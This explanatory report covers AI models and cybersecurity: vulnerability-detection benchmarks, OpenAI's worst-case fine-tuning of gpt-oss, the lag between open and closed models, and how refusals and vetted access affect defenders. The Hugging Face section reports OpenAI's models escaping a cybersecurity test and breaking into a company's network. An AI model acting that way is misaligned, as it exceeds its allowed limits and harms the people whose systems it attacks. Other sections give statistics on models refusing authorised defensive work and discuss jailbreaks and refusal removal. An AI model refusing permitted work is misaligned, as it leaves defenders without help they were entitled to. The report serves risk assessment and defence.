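Comparing the models by F1 hides this result too. OpenVul-Qwen3-4B-GRPO, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to detect vulnerabilities, had an F1 of 0.668, one of the highest of any open model in the study, compared with 0.496 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. But the tuned model flagged 96 percent of functions, and its net score was 0.032, compared with 0.096 for the ordinary model.

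These results are only weak evidence that security training is useless. On a test whose scoring also considers the model's explanation, a 4-billion-parameter model with similar training got 21.1 percent of pairs right, compared with 7.5 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. Another tuned model, VulnLLM-R-7B, used its own answer format instead of the required verdict line for 27 percent of functions. When a language model read its answers, its share of correct pairs rose from 7 to 12 percent. Security tuning may teach a model to work well with particular prompts and information that this test did not provide.

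### Why the scores are so low

Part of the difficulty may lie in the test. Some flaws are visible only in how the rest of a program uses a function, but the models received each function alone. Nobody measured how well human experts would do under the same conditions. Many of the labels come from the assumption that a security fix removed a vulnerability from every function it changed. Earlier researchers found that 20 to 71 percent of the labels in datasets built from such fixes were inaccurate.

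Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether the functions contain usable information by training a simple classifier on the numbers that models compute internally while reading code. For pairs of nearly equal length, the classifier typically ranked the vulnerable function above the patched one 78 percent of the time. The verdicts of the six models they compared, scored in a similar way but on all pairs, ranked the vulnerable function higher only 50 to 57 percent of the time.

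However, the classifier may have learned what a typical patch looks like. When a patch removed code instead of adding it, the classifier did little better than chance. The patched function was longer in 87.5 percent of all pairs, so always picking the shorter function as vulnerable would be right that often.

The researchers used one prompt and did not measure how much a different wording would change the results. They calculated their intervals by resampling pairs of functions rather than whole projects, which may make the intervals too narrow. Much of the code was also public before the models were released, so the answers may have been in some models' training data.

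Results from other researchers differ widely. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 90.8 percent of PrimeVul's pairs correctly. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's test on PrimeVul, no model exceeded 18 percent, and the best result they found in earlier studies for a model without special training was about 22 percent. A gap this large probably reflects differences in procedure as well as in the models, but confirming that would require running the same models under both procedures.

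## Estimating the worst case before weights are released

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can make a copy that is as dangerous as possible and test it in private to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve. In this worst-case fine-tuning, the developer removes the model's refusals and also tries to add new abilities through further training and better tools.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

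Wallace and colleagues estimated the worst case for gpt-oss-120b before its weights were released. OpenAI published their study on August 5, 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist training material and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

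OpenAI's internal safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, track three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers tested whether the model reached the framework's "High" level in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from that level and they doubted modest extra training would change this. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

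The study compared several versions of gpt-oss: the original, a version trained only to comply, and worst-case versions for biology and for cybersecurity. All of them came from a near-final version of the model, not the one OpenAI released.

The main reference point was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. A worst-case copy that scored lower than o3 would presumably be below High too. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

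### The biology results

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own, and the table shows how the worst-case copy did on each. The open-weight models are DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Worst-case copy and o3 | Worst-case copy and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | Copy 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
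| ProtocolQA, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Copy lower | Copy slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Free-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Copy lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench, on experiments that went wrong | Set by 12 specialists with PhDs | Copy lower | Copy clearly higher than all three |

Most of the copy's improvement over the original came from its willingness to comply and its use of a web browser. An attacker who removed the original's refusals and connected it to the internet would therefore already have much of the worst-case copy's capability in biology.

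The conclusion that the copy stayed below o3 is less certain than the table suggests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case copies did about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. o3 was also not far from the danger level, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

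The modified gpt-oss had a clear lead over the other open-weight models only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss also led. An attacker would therefore not need to further train the model OpenAI was about to publish to get that advantage. On the other tests, the modified model's lead was small or absent. When the researchers ran the original gpt-oss without a browser, the fairest match for the other open models, at least one of those models scored at or near its level on most tests.

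The other open models also refused some of the free-form questions, and the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. Because jailbreaks can make answers worse, the answers may understate those models' abilities. This is another reason the comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added.

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues said that their findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The ICLR version of their paper replaces that statement with the view that the net new harm from the release is limited. The test scores alone cannot support this claim. The researchers acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although a model that is cheaper to run or easier to train might also help attackers more.

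### The cybersecurity results

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. On challenges written for professionals, the worst-case copy did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both scored below o3. The tests also included five simulated computer networks, and no model, including o3, could complete an attack on any of them without hints.

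Removing refusals could not have helped on these tests, because the original gpt-oss never refused. Web browsing hardly helped. The copy did not try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

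The model usually failed because it misjudged how long its tools would take, made mistakes in using them or abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that more practice on security tasks made little difference. These failures suggest that the result could change quickly as general agent skills improve.

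The cybersecurity half of the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure what gpt-oss added to the open-weight models that attackers could already download. All the models scored zero on the simulated networks, so those scores cannot be used to rank them or to tell how close each one is to succeeding.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training set was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining, which might restore some of the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. However, the closed model o4-mini, whose biology material had not been cut in the same way, did no better than gpt-oss on biology once the researchers had trained it to comply, which suggests that restoring the material would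 not bring an easy gain.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in its method. One was METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training material, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini because OpenAI had not yet run the final experiments on gpt-oss.

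OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, used data OpenAI could obtain and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that also passed that test might well have counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so it fixed the test and retested every model. It also added training material closer to the test.

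The other urgent recommendations asked OpenAI to:

- show whether more computing time improved the scores;
- describe the imagined attacker more precisely;
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability;
- explain what would make a model count as High.

OpenAI answered the request about refusals by publishing results for the comply-only version.

According to METR, OpenAI said that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, probably because it considered the recommendation about the High level only partly addressed. OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven recommendations for drawing out more ability through training, but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

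METR's main remaining doubt was about the High level. OpenAI had described its decision as a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check whether the worst-case copy scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the level that would have counted against release.

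The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an earlier draft and the published paper. That reference also concerned the thresholds.

The assumptions about the attacker also left out a plausible route to misuse. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider a case where a biotechnology company heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the result. Someone with few resources could then start from the company's version and skip the expensive training.

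### Many small steps

Small additions to marginal risk can add up, as Tse and colleagues warned, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of releases could raise open models to High or beyond even if no single release makes a clear jump.

In this invented example, the best open model in January 2025 scores 40 percent on a dangerous-capability test, and 55 percent would indicate a serious danger. Developers agree to publish any model that beats the current best by no more than 5 points.

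| Release | Score | Lead over the previous best | Lead over the January 2025 model | Has it reached 55%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | +4 points | +4 points | No |
| Second | 48% | +4 points | +8 points | No |
| Third | 52% | +4 points | +12 points | No |
| Fourth | 56% | +4 points | +16 points | Yes |

All four releases satisfy the rule. Each increase may also be too small to distinguish from chance. If the test has 200 tasks and two successive models disagree on 15 percent of them, the 95 percent interval for a 4-point lead runs from about −1.3 to 9.3 points. This includes zero, so every developer could truthfully report no significant increase over the previous model. If the fourth model and the January 2025 model disagree on a quarter of the tasks, the interval for the 16-point lead runs from about 9 to 23 points, which leaves little doubt that the fourth model scores higher.

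Comparing a new model with the current best one is still useful for judging a single release. If a developer withholds the fourth model, attackers still have the third, so withholding it prevents only the harm that the last 4 points would allow. As a general rule, however, the comparison is flawed because it ignores how each release affects later decisions. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard, because once one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, every similar model that follows adds little risk.

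One remedy is to use a fixed threshold alongside the moving baseline. In the example, the fourth release would trigger a review because it passes 55 percent, however small its lead. OpenAI used both tests for gpt-oss, comparing the worst-case copy with its own High level and with other open models. If a rival has already published a model above the threshold, withholding another may prevent little harm, but the developer still has to make that case openly.

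A threshold is of little use to outsiders if the developer can move it or keep it secret. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when new tests come into use, so it suggests that developers at least share concrete, updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that relies on them.

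Another remedy is to freeze the baseline at a stated date and report each new model's lead over it. Researchers can rerun the old open-weight models with current tools and the same worst-case training. However, attackers in 2026 do not have to use a model from January 2025, so the 16-point lead overstates what the fourth release adds for them. Defences may also have improved since then, and a test that was hard at the baseline date may become too easy to separate newer models.

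CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates that last problem. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that evaluates AI models, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview scored 99.5, so anyone who had frozen a baseline on those problems would now see almost no difference between the two models. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent there and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

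Recent open models have replaced one another quickly. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro had replaced it by April 2026, and in June GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model. A month later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. A few points of that difference may come from how the evaluators ran the test, since GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own assessment.

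### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers can also measure the gap between open and closed models in time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, matches each open model with a closed model of similar ability and counts the months between their releases. It estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lag closed models by 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

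AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

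The headline range understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged on the simulated network "The Last Ones". It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for cyberattacks even then, so its lag on this test was longer than seven months. AISI regards results on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also get stuck on a network because it cannot keep to a long plan rather than because it lacks security skill.

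In other evaluations, the estimated lag depended heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks the company had selected, suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand and included some that were not public.

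To combine many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates an ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each task. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The difference in ability can therefore be large even when the lag is eight months.

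A steady lag can also hide rising danger, because open models that always trail closed models by six months become more dangerous just as fast. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

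Kimi K3 has partly closed the gap with the strongest US models. It reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route to the goal. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

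Z.ai's next model appears to be closer still. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, compared with 83.8 for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These narrow leads come from Z.ai's own testing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on ExploitBench. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, which leaves an attacker less to add, so the original model may be closer to its own worst case than gpt-oss was.

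Price matters too, since a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. AISI calculated that a full run on a simulated network, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

### When only one of two models refuses

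Differences in refusal can distort a comparison between an open and a closed model even when both are unmodified. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark with it.

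Scores from that benchmark can't be used to rank the two models' abilities fairly. SaferAI still estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. It must have based the cybersecurity comparison with Opus 4.7 on something other than a completed run of this benchmark.

The refusals are still informative about risk. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." But closed models' refusals can fail too. The Next Web also reports that the safety organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

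CAISI dealt with the problem by testing ability and safeguards under different conditions. It ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off for the ability tests, and ran the closed models as the public receives them for the safeguard tests. Each model kept the refusal training in its weights, so it may still have refused some tasks in the ability tests. If the closed models refused more often than GLM-5.2, their scores would be too low and GLM-5.2 would seem closer to them in ability than it is.

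GLM-5.2 declined most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when the evaluators used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals.

Removing the refusals from these models would therefore probably change their scores on such tests very little, as with gpt-oss. Worst-case training might change them more, but neither institute tried it on GLM-5.2. AISI believes its results understate the open models' abilities only slightly. Wallace and colleagues found that extra security training barely helped gpt-oss, which supports that view. But gpt-oss was a much weaker agent, so the finding may not apply to models that can already get a third of the way through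 a corporate network attack.

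## What refusals cost defenders and what open models supply

Someone who investigates a break-in has to read the intruder's commands, take apart malicious software and trace stolen passwords. Requests for help with this work can look much like an attacker's, and a language model may refuse both. Defenders can try to avoid refusals by running an open-weight model on their own computers or by asking a provider to relax the safeguards on a hosted one. A study of student defenders and a real investigation in 2026 suggest that refusals hinder defenders, but neither measures how much.

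### Refusals in a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer networks against attacks by professional testers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests for help that students made to language models during the competition. The competition authorises this work, so the researchers treat every refusal as a mistake.

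The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. All three date from 2024. The paper does not make clear whether they received the same requests, so part of the difference may come from what the students asked.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points in a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
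| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an attack word / without one | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authority / without one | 21.8% / 11.6% |

The models refused requests containing any of 11 attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times as often as all other requests. The researchers did not match the requests in the two groups, although the paper's abstract calls them "semantically equivalent". A request that mentions a payload may also ask for something riskier, so the ratio mixes the effect of the word with the effect of the task.

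The published rates also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, and that the models refused roughly 36 of these. There were 291 refusals in total, so most must have had some other trigger. Campbell and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained classifiers to predict refusals. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while one that used only attack words and statements of authority scored 0.57. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones, whatever the exact words.

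Students who stated their authority, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, got more refusals. Attackers also claim to have permission, and models may have learned to distrust such claims. In something closer to a matched test, the researchers had a language model rewrite refused requests without the statement of authority, and the group's refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. However, the one rewritten request they print also changes other words. A model whose answers vary from run to run will also accept some refused requests on a second try, and the researchers do not report resending the originals unchanged to measure this. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50 percent for requests with both an attack word and a statement of authority, seems to be based on only about ten requests.

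The method of counting refusals adds more uncertainty. A program searched each answer for stock phrases, including warnings about misuse. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and judged 35 percent to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50 percent, so Campbell and colleagues regard their rates as upper bounds. The program counts a complete answer that ends with a warning as a refusal, and models probably add such warnings more often when a request mentions an exploit. The error could therefore inflate the 2.72 ratio as well as the overall rate. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2 percent as outright refusals only, but the paper's figure also includes vague answers that avoid practical detail.

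The study also doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the students, who could rephrase a question or look elsewhere. The paper lists comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score among its methods but doesn't give the result. The researchers argue that refusals would do more damage to an automated agent, which might fail to secure a computer and still report the job as done.

### The Hugging Face investigation

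In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models had done it after escaping from a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used other models to investigate. Its staff needed to reconstruct the order of more than 17,000 logged events, list the passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

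Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the log with hosted commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, though this is an estimate and not a measured comparison. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the company's credentials inside its network.

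A later timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the code the intruder had encrypted. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. She quotes the company's report that they "refused a large part of that work", so they may have accepted some of it.

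GLM-5.2 was published with its safety training in place, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had removed its refusals. It declined most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but did not refuse this job. The case supports keeping a capable open model ready, but it does not show that defenders need copies with the refusals removed.

The case also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 analysed the logs better than Opus or Fable would have without safeguards. No one has reported running both kinds of model on the same logs, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's findings. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face also used a quantised build from Nvidia rather than the ordinary release.

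Timing helped the company too. Fortune (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, less than a month before the attack began. The same analysis might have gone worse with an older open model.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals favour attackers, who can use models without safeguards while defenders keep to approved ones. Hugging Face's experience only partly supports this, because its staff could download an open model as easily as any attacker. The disadvantage is greatest for organisations that lack the hardware to run a model, allow only hosted services or have no local model ready when an attack begins. Judging the overall effect of the safeguards would also require counting the attackers they stopped, which neither the student study nor the Hugging Face case does. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

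### Vetted access for defenders

AI companies have responded by relaxing safeguards for defenders whose identity and work they have checked. The first level of OpenAI's programme, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on several general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis and incident response, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards at this level. Daybreak Red extends the reduction to Astra and adds models specialised in cybersecurity. Red is for organisations that do authorised penetration testing or similar work, and individuals can apply only for Blue.

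Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, has three levels. Defense Access covers investigation and malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested how much the level matters by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, with five attempts at each, and changing only the safeguards.

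| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model succeeded in 68 percent of attempts under Red Team Access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6 percent success rate without safeguards, so the Red Team safeguards had almost no effect on the model's success rate in this test. The challenges require a model to plan and carry out multistage cyber operations, and Anthropic presumably wants to block much of that under Defense Access. The 46 blocked attempts therefore don't show how often someone with Defense Access would encounter refusals while reading logs.

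Vetted access is hard to obtain during an attack. Anthropic aims to review applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but its *Cyber Verification Program* page says the Red Team reviews are running late. The recorded attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days. A company that applied for Defense Access as soon as such an attack began could wait for almost half of it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in and urged other defenders to apply in advance.

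Approval does not guarantee that a request will go through. In most business accounts, an administrator must first turn on access for particular staff or projects, and both companies warn that some blocks may remain. Anthropic also requires firms that investigate break-ins for clients to get a separate approval for each service they offer, which takes about a week. Customers, with some exemptions, must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. For an investigator, that data may include logs full of stolen passwords.

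Defenders can also lose access to hosted models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter of protest. Administrative errors can interrupt access too. OpenAI apologised for an error that made some Daybreak users verify themselves again, and told them that reapplying did not guarantee they would regain access.

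Even approved defenders may not get the models they want. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from some security researchers that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards.

For an organisation that applies early, vetted access still offers stronger models than those available for download, needs no special hardware and lets the provider watch for abuse. A local model takes preparation too, since someone has to install it, check it and learn its weaknesses before an emergency. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends using both and switching between them as the job requires. She teaches a course on local models for investigators, so she has an interest in their use, but her advice doesn't depend on open models being better.

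### A comparison that could settle the question

A direct test would give the same archived logs to four systems:

1. a hosted model with standard safeguards;
2. the same hosted model under vetted access;
3. an original open-weight model;
4. a refusal-removed copy of that open model.

The logs should come from exercises or past break-ins where the attacker's actions are known, so that experts can write a list of correct findings before any model is run on the data. Researchers would replace real passwords and personal details with placeholders, because everything given to the hosted model goes to its provider. All four systems need the same instructions, tools, time limit and number of retries. A blocked request counts as a missed finding, and the researchers record separately whether an external filter or the model stopped it. The graders should not know which system wrote which report.

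Suppose the archive contains 200 attacker actions that a good investigation should find. These results are invented.

| System | Correct findings | False findings | Time to a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, standard safeguards | 40 | 2 | 3 hours |
| Hosted model, vetted access | 170 | 15 | 4 hours |
| Original open model | 150 | 20 | 6 hours |
| Refusal-removed copy | 154 | 45 | 6 hours |

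The hosted model finds 130 more actions under vetted access than with standard safeguards, and this difference measures what a defender without approval loses to the safeguards. In July, Hugging Face had to choose between a hosted model with standard safeguards and an open model. Here, the original open model finds 110 more actions than the hosted model with standard safeguards, but 20 fewer than the hosted model under vetted access. Without the vetted arm, a researcher might conclude that the open model was better at analysing logs, when it only refused less often.

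Removing the open model's refusals adds four correct findings and 25 false ones. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false finding, the modified copy adds more than eight hours of work. The shift could also go the other way, as it did in most of the copies Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, and the copy would then miss real attacker actions. The test therefore has to count both false findings and missed actions.

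Timing should start at the first request and end when an analyst has a usable report, including any rephrasing and checking. The wait for approval should be recorded separately, since it adds no delay during an attack if the company applied months before. Both open models should also run at the same numerical precision.

Findings from the same incident are related, so the 200 findings should come from many incidents, and the researchers should compare the systems incident by incident. They could also add a much smaller open model. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be enough for an organisation that cannot afford the hardware for GLM-5.2, and the company's experience does not show whether it would be.

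### Open models as simulated attackers

Security teams can also use an open-weight model to simulate attacks. To test a defence, such as a new alarm system or stricter permissions, a team lets an AI agent attack an isolated copy of its network and counts how often the agent succeeds. The isolation has to be strict, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment.

A hosted model with standard safeguards is a poor choice for the attacker. Opus 5.5 failed all 50 attempts in Anthropic's test because the safeguards blocked the first prompt, so any network tested that way would have looked secure. With a downloaded model, a team can use the same attacker before and after it changes the defence. Results will still vary between runs, so each test needs many attempts.

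A defence looks strong when it is tested against a weak attacker. In "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average. It would seldom reach a defence that protects step 20, so testing with GLM-5.2 would reveal little about that defence.

The effect is easy to calculate:

share of attacks that succeed = share that reach the defence × share of those that get past it

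In an invented example, attackers who reach a defence get past it 40 percent of the time. A weak attacker reaches it in 10 percent of attempts and a strong one in 90 percent.

| | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the defence | 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% | 0.90 × 0.40 = 36% |
| Attacks that fail | 96% | 64% |
| Successes in 50 attempts, defence off | 5 | 45 |
| Successes in 50 attempts, defence on | 2 | 18 |

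A team that used only the weak attacker might report that its network withstands 96 percent of attacks. Running the same attacks with the defence turned off would show that most of them fail even without it. If every attack that reaches the disabled defence succeeds, the defence cuts successes from five to two with the weak attacker and from 45 to 18 with the stronger one. Both are reductions of 60 percent, but the second is much stronger evidence that the defence works, because chance could easily produce a fall from five to two.

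The correction assumes that both attackers are equally good at getting past the defence once they reach it. But a stronger attacker may find a way around it that a weaker one would never try, so if a team tests only with a weak model, the 60 percent figure may not hold for other attackers.

Persistence matters as well as skill. If each attempt succeeds 4 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

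1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56

According to Forlini, most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, but together they gave the attacker access. A cheap open model also lets testers make many attempts. Teams should therefore report the number of attempts and the chance that at least one succeeds, as well as the success rate per attempt.

A refusal-removed copy can be useful as a simulated attacker because it is less likely to refuse partway through a test. But removing refusals can damage reasoning, so the copy may be weaker than its original, and the team should first compare the two on harmless technical tasks. A security-tuned model is not necessarily a stronger choice, since such models did poorly at detecting vulnerabilities.

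Keeping the attacker fixed also has a drawback. Open models improve within months, and a team that always tests against the same one may build a defence suited to that model's attacks. The team can keep the old attacker to measure its progress, and add the strongest current open model and human testers to see how well the defence holds up now. It should also reserve at least one attacker for the final test.

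## Ethical and legal limits on using models that do not refuse

A model that never refuses can give dangerous answers to anyone who gets hold of it. Before using one, researchers have to decide whether they need it, who must approve the work and how to isolate the model. Afterwards, they have to decide what to publish and whether to keep the weights.

Security researchers have no universally accepted ethics standard, but many start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. The first three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to medical and behavioural research on people. Beneficence, which matters most here, means weighing the likely harm to everyone the research could affect against the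 benefit to society, excluding the researcher's own benefit.

USENIX, which runs a major security conference, required every paper submitted for 2026 to include an ethics appendix. By default, the appendix lists the people the research could affect, the possible harms and the reasons for going ahead. USENIX also warns that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it. For 2027, it made the appendix optional but can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It expects established methods to need little ethical analysis.

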